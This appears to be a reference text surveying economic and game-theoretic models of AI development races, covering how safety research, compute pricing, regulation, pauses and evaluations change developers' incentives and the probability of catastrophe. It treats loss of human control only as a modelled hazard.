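Modeling Cooperation notes that a breakthrough can leave the total risk higher than before only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins, which the group considers highly unlikely in practice. The group also notes that the model treats the performance boundary as fixed. If safety research helps developers invent more capable systems, the boundary moves and some risk compensation will occur even among companies at the boundary, though probably less than among those far from it.

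### When research increases the risk

Research can increase the total risk in the race between two states described earlier, in which each state's knowledge of a technology grows over time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft), each state can deploy the strongest version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without danger.

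In their illustrative figures, each attempt at the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. The strong version has only a 5 percent chance of achieving nothing, but a higher chance of disaster. Suppose two states are level, neither has mastered the technology, and the enmity between them is 0.3. The rules of the game then imply that both can settle on the weaker version if the strong one has more than about a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster. Below that, each state would switch to the strong version even if its rival did not.

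If the strong version's danger is 22 percent, the race can therefore be fairly safe, with about a 9 percent chance of ending in disaster. If safety research cuts that danger to 18 percent, both states start using the strong version, and the chance of disaster rises to about 19 percent. Research would have to cut the danger to about 8 percent to make the race as safe as it was before.

The same research helps if the states are more hostile. At an enmity of 0.6, they use the strong version even when its danger is 22 percent, because losing is so bad for them. Cutting the danger to 18 percent lowers the chance of disaster from about 23 to 19 percent. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model, but it makes small safety improvements more likely to backfire, because less hostile states may be holding back and the improvement can lead them to stop.

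Stafford and colleagues prove a version of this result for evenly matched states, if the weaker version is safe enough and moderately effective. When one state leads, they rely on numerical calculations. They always analyze the safest equilibrium available, but actual rivals might already be using the strong version when the research arrives, and would then benefit from it.

Stafford and colleagues give autonomous weapons as an example from current policy. Major military powers have refrained from deploying fully autonomous weapons because they fear mistakes. Partial advances in safety could persuade them that the weapons are safe enough to deploy while substantial risks remain. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it reduces the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose that version instead.

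### Buying safety and performance

In these models, developers respond to research that someone else has done. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets developers pay for safety themselves. Each developer buys as much computing power as it wants and divides it between safety and performance, so it can have more of both by spending more. This is impossible in the Armstrong model.

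A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance of all developers, so a small advantage makes winning slightly more likely instead of certain. The winner earns a prize, and a disaster costs every developer something. Jensen and colleagues measure safety as odds, so a safety of 4 means odds of four to one against causing a disaster, or an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. They use these formulas:

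performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly the output of each grows with computing power. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of building a system aligned with human values instead of an equally capable one that is not. The tax may be small or even negative for a product such as a self-driving car, because few people would buy an unsafe one.

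Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance. Performance rises by 41 percent. If θ is 2, the more capable system is so much harder to make safe that the extra safety work doesn't make up for it, and the odds against a disaster fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, a 74 percent chance of avoiding one. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1, or 83 percent. The odds stay the same when θ equals α/β, which is 1 here.

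This ratio also determines how the price of computing power affects safety when developers are identical. Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes the outcome safer if θ is above α/β and more dangerous if it is below. Raising the price slows everyone down, so the result shows when slowing down helps even though it also leaves developers with less to spend on safety. There is little evidence on which side of the threshold AI falls. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments showing that AI performance grows with computing power in roughly the way they assume, but they cite far fewer experiments on safety.

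They also study a government that can make computing power cheaper for one developer. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of a disaster as close to zero as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend the extra computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely, because the race is still close enough to make cutting corners worthwhile. The result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. If a more powerful system also earned more, the developer might spend its subsidy on performance even without a close rival.

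If the government can afford only a modest subsidy and the safety tax is large, it usually does better to help the developer that is more productive at performance research. Helping the less productive one would bring the two closer and increase the pressure on both. In one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, when the safety tax is very high, subsidising neither developer is safest.

Helping the more careful developer does not always work either. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. If its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the safety-conscious developer does more good. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidizing the rival may do more good. A careful developer that gets ahead may push its rival to neglect safety, whereas a less careful developer feels less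 pressure when it is ahead, and the careful one will not sacrifice much safety to catch up.

The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. He expects subsidies that depend on a developer's behaviour, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, to work much better.

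### More firms and more resources

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers can buy as much computing power as they want. In the working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe ("doom") but delays AGI.

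In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous, because each firm has more rivals to beat and so shifts resources from safety to speed. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, extra teams increase the danger by narrowing the gap between the two strongest.

With enough firms, each will race even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an article from the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work (UChicago Harris, 2026), that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part. Suppose that AGI will arrive whatever any one firm does, with a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 1, and that a safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it. A firm that could decide whether AGI should exist would say no, because its expected gain is at most 0.4 and its expected loss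 is 0.6. But if nine rivals are already racing, staying out is worth −0.6, while joining as an equal is worth −0.56 because it brings a one-in-ten chance of the prize. The firm therefore joins, provided that it adds little to the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues calculate a critical market size, above which firms race for something with a negative expected value. Giving every firm extra resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris, it can also make development safer in markets with few firms, because firms have enough to spend on both safety and capability. Above the critical size, extra resources increase the risk of doom once AGI arrives.

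This reversal could arise because extra resources bring the end of the race closer. A firm that expects to gain from the race then has less reason to gamble on finishing first, because its expected gain is nearer. A firm that expects the race to leave it worse off has more reason to gamble, because the harm is nearer and winning looks better by comparison. A limit on computing power could therefore improve safety in a crowded race, where firms expect to be worse off, and reduce it in a race between two or three firms that expect to gain.

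Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and less on speed, its competitors should also slow down rather than speed up, and all of them may be better off. This is one reason a firm might ask for regulation that binds the whole industry. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed may achieve much less. In an illustrative calibration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), making every racing laboratory use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent.

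### Weak safety rules

A safety requirement can also fail because companies leave safety work to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The builder first chooses how safe to make its system, the specialist can then make it safer, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the builder's system, the finished product, or both.

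In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and the cost to each company is proportional to the square of the safety it adds. Suppose each unit of safety earns each company 1, and adding *x* units costs *x*². Without regulation, the two companies each add 0.5, because any further safety would cost them more than it would earn. The finished product has a safety of 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

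If the regulator requires a safety of 0.9 from the specialist alone, the finished product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The builder knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 regardless, so it can add nothing and still receive 0.9 in revenue, which is more than its earlier profit of 0.75. The specialist does all the work, at a cost of 0.81, and is left with a profit of 0.09.

A stricter rule works better in this example. If the specialist must reach 1.2, it would lose money without help, so the builder adds just enough safety, about 0.1, to keep it in business. The finished product reaches 1.2, but almost all the profit goes to the builder. If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the builder and 1.2 from the specialist, safety is still 1.2, and each company makes 0.84. Both are better off than without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its share. Laufer and colleagues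 describe the rule as a commitment device. They find that backfiring occurs in a wide range of settings where, without regulation, the builder would have invested in safety and the specialist would have made a profit.

The companies in this model are not racing, and customers pay for safety. They respond to a rule by doing less safety work, whereas in risk compensation they respond to greater safety by taking more risk. Both can happen at once, since a laboratory that expects a university or a government to produce safety research might cut its own safety budget and also go faster.

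### The Armstrong race with free research

The original model by Armstrong and colleagues can be used to calculate how much of the gain from safety research is offset when rivals speed up, if developers are given a source of safety that doesn't slow them down. This extension is this reference's own arithmetic, not a result from their paper. A developer's safety is now the sum of its delay *d*, which sets it back in the race as before, and its research *r*, which does not. The developer with the highest *c* − *d* wins.

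The lead is again 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, so safety without research is 0.4. As before, the leader delays until the follower is indifferent between overtaking and losing. The follower can overtake with a delay just under *d* − 0.2, while losing is worth half of the leader's safety to it.

Now suppose both developers have research that adds 0.1 to their safety. Overtaking is worth *d* − 0.2 + 0.1, and losing is worth 0.5(*d* + 0.1). These are equal when *d* is 0.3. The leader's delay has fallen by 0.1, which cancels the gain from research, so its safety is still 0.4. Research has made overtaking safer for the follower, so the leader has had to speed up to discourage it.

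This continues until shared research reaches 0.2, when the leader's delay is also 0.2. After that, the leader doesn't need to speed up any more, because a follower that starts 0.2 behind cannot overtake it even with no delay. The follower has no delay left to give up, much like a company at the performance boundary. More research therefore increases safety one for one, and with shared research of 0.3, safety is 0.5.

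If only the leader has research worth 0.1 and the follower knows about it, overtaking is worth *d* − 0.2 to the follower and losing is worth 0.5(*d* + 0.1). These are equal when *d* is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. The research adds 0.1 directly, and another 0.1 because a follower that expects a safer winner is more willing to lose, which lets the leader take more time.

If the follower wrongly believes that the leader has no research, it values losing at only 0.5*d*. The leader can then delay by at most 0.4, and its safety is 0.5. The leader keeps the direct benefit of the research but loses the extra time.

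Research that only the follower has makes the race more dangerous. If it is worth 0.05 and the leader knows about it, overtaking is worth *d* − 0.2 + 0.05 to the follower and losing is worth 0.5*d*. These are equal when *d* is 0.3, so safety falls to 0.3. The follower's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.15 because the leader delays less. If the leader does not know about the research, it keeps its delay at 0.4, and the follower overtakes it with safety just under 0.25.

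| Who has research | Amount | Leader's delay | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Leader, and the follower knows | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Leader, and the follower believes there is none | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Follower, and the leader knows | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

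When both developers know what the other has, and the follower still has some delay to give up, the winner's safety is

(lead + leader's research − follower's research) ÷ enmity.

Only the difference in research counts, and it works exactly like a larger lead. This is why research that both developers share cancels out.

### What drives the result

In the example, both developers are better off if the leader keeps its safety research to itself than if it shares it. The leader's payoff is 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the follower's is 0.3 instead of 0.2. This result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Jensen and colleagues' base case, any developer can cause one, and a follower without the leader's research would then be more dangerous to everyone. *Information in risky technology races*, a forum post on a related model, recommends giving safety knowledge to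 the leader when losers can also cause a disaster. It also cautions against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

Sharing may also change the enmity, which the example holds fixed. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust between rivals. If sharing research worth 0.1 lowered the enmity from 0.5 to 0.33, safety would rise to 0.6, as high as when the leader kept the research private. A smaller drop in enmity would produce part of this gain.

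The calculation also uses the safest equilibrium in each case, but the less safe equilibria of the original game exist here too. Without research, the worst of them has a safety of 0.2, and shared research worth 0.1 raises that to 0.3. Shared research can therefore make the worst equilibrium safer even where it adds nothing to the safest one.

Another assumption is that research does not slow the leader down. If each unit of research set the leader back by half a unit, private research worth 0.1 would raise the leader's safety only to 0.5, even if the follower were fully informed. If each unit set the leader back by a full unit, research would be equivalent to delay and would add nothing.

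The weakest assumption is that research adds the same amount of safety however much a developer delays. If shared research instead removes 10 percent of whatever risk remains, it helps a hasty developer more, because that developer has more risk to remove. The follower then gives up only 0.18 of safety to overtake, instead of 0.2. The leader's safety *s* must satisfy *s* − 0.18 = 0.5*s*, which gives 0.36. This is lower than the 0.4 reached without any research, so sharing the research makes the race more dangerous. Safety rises above 0.4 only if the research removes more than a quarter of the remaining risk.

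The result reverses if the research mainly helps careful developers. For example, a technique that takes months of testing to apply would do little for a follower that had to skip the testing to win. The follower would then have to give up more safety than before to overtake, and the leader could delay longer. In both cases, the amount of research is fixed before the race begins, so a developer that delays learns nothing more during the extra time.

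## How slowing down and safety research work together

One of the main reasons to delay is to do safety research in the meantime. Studying this reason requires a model in which safety depends on time and research together.

### Time multiplied by research

The simplest way to combine them is the formula

probability that a system is safe = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how fast that research makes progress. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies it to two states racing to deploy AGI. At a rate of 0.1 a month, six months of research gives a 45 percent chance of a safe system, a year gives 70 percent and two years give 91 percent.

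Tan keeps λ constant, so a state can make its system safer only by waiting. If the rate instead depends on research spending *k*, the chance of a safe system becomes 1 − e^(−λ(*k*)τ). Because the rate is multiplied by the waiting time τ, doubling either has the same effect. If a state that spends nothing also learns nothing, it needs both research spending and time to make its system safer.

Economists call two choices complements if doing more of one raises the benefit of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Waiting and safety research can be either. Suppose a state has already waited twelve months. If the research rate λ is 0.02 per month, a thirteenth month raises the chance of a safe system by 1.6 percentage points. At 0.04 it adds 2.4 points, so faster research strengthens the case for waiting. At 0.4 it adds only 0.3 points, because the system is almost certainly safe already.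 Waiting and research change from complements to substitutes when λτ, the research rate times the months waited, reaches 1, which is when the chance of a safe system is 63 percent.

In Tan's model, a catastrophe ruins both states, whichever one causes it. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy, because a state faces the same danger whether it or its rival deploys first. If the loser gets nothing, a state will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than the cost of deployment divided by the chance of success. With a cost of 1, research that raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent lowers this threshold from 2 to 1.25, so better research can lead to earlier deployment. These results assume that the rival would deploy at the same moment with an equally safe system. If one state's waiting led the other to wait too, both could do more research,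 and the size of the catastrophe would affect when they deploy.

The formula leaves out the cost of research and any danger during the wait.

### Gan's takeoff model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes both slowing down and safety research in a model that several of his working papers share. He is the only author of these papers. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of the output. The risk figures are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan presents his results as what those judgments imply, not as estimates.

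The model covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control.

A laboratory's computing power, *K*, doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does. The laboratory divides it into shares for customers (*i*), capability research (*x*) and safety research (*s*):

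*i* + *x* + *s* = 1.

At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Capability then grows at a monthly pace of

pace = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The factor φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period because stronger models do AI research faster. A laboratory's pace grows with the square root of its computing power, so doubling the pace takes four times the computing power. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the period only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because the slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

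The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, starts at zero and grows each month by

σ × *y*(*s*), where *y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05).

The constant σ is 0.086, the knowledge gained in a month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and might come, for example, from studying models already in use. Raising the safety share to 20 percent makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and using all computing power for safety makes it 2.74 times as fast.

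Knowledge enters the hazard through the factor e^(−*S*):

hazard = (state hazard at *F* + step hazard at *F* × pace) × e^(−*S*).

A year at the 5 percent share adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. A year at a 20 percent share adds 1.55, which multiplies it by about 0.21. As in the simple formula, time and the speed of learning multiply each other in the exponent, but in Gan's model the laboratory's existing systems remain dangerous while it learns.

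Gan bases the value of σ on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which suggested that the risk would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period and chooses the σ that produces 40 percent. The factor of 0.36 therefore reflects the group's opinion about how much a year would help, and is not evidence that a year of safety research would remove nearly two-thirds of the danger.

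The 75 percent is also high compared with other estimates. Gan cites a forecast of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, though these do not assume a takeoff at full speed. He also reports a version of his main results that starts from 25 percent.

### When an extra month lowers risk

An extra month of delay gives the laboratory more knowledge, which lowers the hazard still to come. It also adds a month of exposure to the current model. If the laboratory pauses and then follows the same path as before, Gan shows that a month is worth

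*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead and *w* is the current state hazard. At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 (which corresponds to a 75 percent probability) and *w* is only 0.002. The month therefore removes about 0.12 of hazard and adds almost none.

Later in the period, *w* rises because the current model is more dangerous, and *A* shrinks because less development remains for new knowledge to make safer. In this scenario, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. From month 15.9 onward, pausing at the usual safety share increases the risk, because the laboratory would be exposed to a dangerous system while learning little that could still help.

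If safety research produced no knowledge, *m* would be zero and a month of waiting would only add exposure. Gan proves that holding capability research at a constant lower share would then always raise the risk. Cutting it to 7.7 percent stretches the period to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Without that knowledge, the racing laboratories in Gan's model would neither slow down nor want a rule that made all of them slow down.

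A full pause can help even when safety research makes no progress, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.03 of exposure and removes 0.20 later, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If very rapid gains are disproportionately dangerous, the chips left unused during the pause could make it harmful, a concern known as compute overhang.

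As in the simple formula, more productive safety research also changes the value of a month of delay. It raises *m*, but it lowers *A*, because the laboratory already has more protection. At the racing pace the two effects nearly cancel, and Gan finds that making research 10 percent more productive lowers the value of a month by 2 percent. At the very slow pace that laboratories would choose together, it lowers the value by 33 percent. Research and delay become substitutes at that pace, because most of the danger that either could remove is already gone.

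### Three laboratories in a race

Gan puts three laboratories into this model. Each chooses a constant share of computing power for capability research and keeps 5 percent for safety. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory keeps the value of its own business, and they compete for a prize that makes up half of the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

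When the three laboratories race, each uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a rule set the same capability research share for all three, a share of 0.06 percent would maximise their combined payoff. The period would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

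Gan also forces every laboratory to use more of its computing power for safety:

| Safety share | Capability research when racing | Catastrophe probability when racing | Catastrophe probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

As safety improves, the racing laboratories speed up. When 25 percent goes to safety, they put all the rest into capability research, and the period shrinks to about 16 months.

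However, risk compensation explains only part of why the probability remains above 50 percent. If the laboratories had kept capability research at 50 percent, Gan's equations would give a probability of about 46 percent. The laboratories lose about a quarter of the safety gain by speeding up. Even without the speedup, the gain would be limited, because a fivefold increase in the safety share makes learning only 1.6 times as fast and the race leaves little time to learn.

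The size of the response is also doubtful. The laboratories put 75 percent of their computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety, which leaves none for customers. They accept this because their payoff excludes income from customers during the takeoff period. Actual companies depend on that income to pay for chips, so they would probably speed up less.

### What makes the laboratories race

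Gan breaks down the incentive to race using a three-part "hurdle", the amount of hazard a month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it.

The first is impatience. Waiting a month reduces the value of future profits by 0.25 percent, so an industry that chose its speed together would accept any month of delay that reduced the hazard by at least 0.0025.

A laboratory that chooses alone also ignores the hazard it imposes on the others. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the hazard from its own speed, so it will accept a month of delay only if that month removes three times as much hazard, or 0.75 percent.

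The third part of the hurdle is 7.5 percentage points, because each month of delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. The total is about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the hurdle for the industry as a whole.

To measure how much the contest adds to the final risk, Gan removes the incentives one at a time. If the prize goes to a random laboratory, the laboratories cut capability research to 0.33 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If they still compete for the prize but count all of the hazard they add, capability research is 3.1 percent and the probability is 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in the version that starts from a risk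 of 25 percent.

The contest's large share follows partly from how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that the laboratories use half of their computing power for capability research, and chose a contest strong enough to make them do so despite a 75 percent risk. Laboratories might also race because they think the risk is much lower. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the hurdle at the same racing speed is only 1.7 percent. No contest in the model, however strong, produces a race at that speed if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

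In this model, one laboratory cannot do much by slowing down on its own. If it adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of the one from a rule that binds all three. Rivals also slow down in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but in Gan's they respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize is small enough.

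### Who gives up the computing power

More computing power for safety must come from either serving customers or capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows the laboratory down, so the choice of source determines whether safety research is combined with slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources by how much using each one reduces the hazard per unit of service that customers lose.

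The main scenario allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of computing power and safety takes a constant share from customers, safety can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating this safety work early in the period lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss of services. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent when capability is halfway up the scale. Early safety work does better because its findings protect all later development, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

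Each percentage point moved to safety research from capability research, rather than from customers, delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety knowledge has longer to accumulate, so the point removes 25 percent more hazard than one taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models, and for any computing power that becomes available when capability research ends.

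The better source therefore depends on how much of the computing power that capability research no longer needs can be used by customers. At the 11.5 percent budget, the two sources are equally good if customers have a 63.5 percent share after the period ends. If customers could use everything that capability research no longer needs, their share would rise to 95 percent and they would lose a lot from a delay, so it is better to take computing power from them during the takeoff. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent, they would lose little from a delay, and it is better to take some of the computing power from capability research.

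The 63.5 percent threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. In the baseline, the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity. If it rises with the fourth root, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so capability research is always the better source of computing power. If it rises with the power of three-quarters, the threshold falls to 43 percent, so customers are the better source even if they can use no more computing power later. A laboratory that already uses more than about 64 percent of its computing power for research should also slow down, because each percentage point it gives up then causes less delay.

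Gan points out that, according to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers, which would favour slowing capability research. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

At this budget, slowing down lowers the risk under the front-loaded plan by at most about one percentage point. It helps more when safety research takes more services from customers. If customers give up 69 percent of their services during the period, the best plan that doesn't slow capability research has a 30 percent probability of catastrophe. Allowing the laboratory to slow down as well lowers this to between 14.5 and 21 percent, depending on how much customers can use afterwards. When customers have already given up that much, each further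 point taken from them hurts them more, while the loss from slowing down is about the same as before.

### Six rules for pacing a laboratory

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules for pacing a laboratory, or holding it below full speed, and Gan compares them with two variants of his own. The rules affect the two kinds of research differently.

| Rule | What the laboratory must do | Capability research | Safety research |
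|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety | Slower | More |
| All-inference pause | Use all computing power to serve customers | Stops | No dedicated computing power |
| Pause with safety | Move computing power from capability to safety research | Stops | Much more |
| Research-model lag | Do AI research only with models from some months earlier | Slower | Unchanged |
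| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety | Unchanged | More |
| Ceiling | Keep the monthly hazard below a limit | Slower when the limit requires it | More when the limit requires it |

The AI Futures Project's examples include minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, a nine-month lag, and a maximum risk of 1 percent a month for each company.

A pause can therefore either support safety research or stop most of it. The next table compares three twelve-month pauses at the start of the takeoff period. After each pause, the laboratory follows its full-speed path a year late. The first and third are the two pauses in Gan's list, and the second leaves the safety share at 5 percent. The probabilities follow from Gan's formula.

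| Use of computing power during the pause | Safety share | Learning speed | Hazard removed by the first month | Pausing stops helping after | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to customers | 0% | 0.5 | 0.06 | Month 14.8 | 57% |
| Safety share unchanged | 5% | 1 | 0.12 | Month 15.9 | 40% |
| Capability research moves to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 0.26 | Month 16.7 | 15% |

The delay is the same length in each row, but the risk after a year's pause ranges from 15 to 57 percent. Even the all-inference pause lowers the risk from 75 percent, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning continues without dedicated computing power. If that learning stopped too, the formula would give about 76 percent, slightly worse than no pause. A pause that supports safety research is also less effective if the laboratory then resumes at its full research share, because the laboratory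 uses the chips it has gained to catch up. In one such case the risk is 20 percent.

Gan also describes a stronger combination, which he calls "learn-then-replay". The laboratory spends a year using all of its computing power for safety research. It then repeats the full-speed path. Its total computing power has quadrupled by then, so this path takes only an eighth of it instead of half. If the laboratory uses the rest for safety, the probability of catastrophe falls to 2 percent. Customers receive no services for 30 months, which makes the plan hard for a private company to accept.

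These results depend on how much safety research reduces hazard, which nobody has measured. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule in his scenario can keep the hazard below his ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

In Gan's baseline, a laboratory learns as quickly from the first model of the takeoff period as from the last. Advocates of racing reject this assumption because they expect progress in alignment research to depend on stronger models.

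Some AI companies have based their safety plans on this idea. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align stronger systems. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Google DeepMind also expects future AI to improve human oversight or even replace the need for it. They note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its plan in 2024 and reportedly did not give the team the promised 20 percent of computing power. Better models may therefore do little for safety research if competition keeps companies from using them for it.

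Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make technical safety research less likely to be effective. Researchers can keep studying and using the strongest existing models during a pause. Dario Amodei, whose call for slower development Gan cites, believes that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. He thinks slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

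The dispute is partly about when a leading laboratory should slow down. It may have only about a year to spare, which it could use early or save until it has better models to work with. Gan models a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research, under two different assumptions. In one version, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period. In the other, half of what is learned at the start is no longer useful by the end, because lessons from weak models do not fully apply to strong ones.

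Neither change alone gives much reason to delay a pause. When only productivity rises, the best time to pause is still the start. When only the value of old knowledge declines, the best time is about two months in, but the benefit of waiting is negligible. With both changes, the best time is about nine months in. Pausing then gives a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start and 75 percent without a pause.

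A larger rise in productivity would favour a later pause more strongly. If almost nothing learned from early models applied to later ones, a laboratory that paused early would use up its lead and gain very little, and the case for moving quickly and pausing just before the most dangerous systems would be much stronger. But a laboratory that paused late would be waiting with a more dangerous model, and it would have to judge correctly when to stop. In Gan's scenario, capability passes through the second half of its range in about three months, so a small error in timing could have serious consequences.

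In this model, an early pause adds little risk while it lasts because early systems are not very dangerous. At the start of the period, a pause lowers the overall risk if a month of research removes more than about 0.2 percent of later hazard. Gan assumes that it removes 8.3 percent. So even if advocates of racing are right that early research is much less productive, an early pause could still lower the risk. To show that it is a mistake, they would need evidence that a pause of the same length would remove more hazard later, or that the laboratory would lose its lead and a less careful rival would finish first.

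## Evaluation: finding out how dangerous a system is

A laboratory that plans to race first and pause later has to recognise when its systems have become too dangerous. Evaluation can provide that information, but it lowers risk only if the result leads someone to delay the system, fix it or refuse to release it.

### Detection and response

In an example invented for this report, suppose one in five new systems is dangerous, and a dangerous system causes a catastrophe half the time if a developer releases it unfixed. Without testing, the risk of catastrophe from each new system is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

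Now suppose a test catches 80 percent of dangerous systems. If the developer heeds every alarm, only the 4 percent of systems that are dangerous and pass the test still threaten anyone, and the risk falls to 2 percent. If competition leads the developer to ignore half of the alarms, it also releases another 8 percent of systems that it had reason to think were dangerous, and the risk is 6 percent. In general,

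risk = 10% × (1 − share of dangerous systems caught × share of alarms heeded).

| Dangerous systems caught | All alarms heeded | Half heeded | None heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 10% |

A perfect test leaves more than twice as much risk when the developer ignores half its alarms as the 80 percent test does when the developer acts on all of them. Detection and response are complements. Catching another tenth of the dangerous systems lowers the risk by one percentage point if the developer acts on every alarm, by half a point if it acts on half of them, and not at all if it ignores them all.

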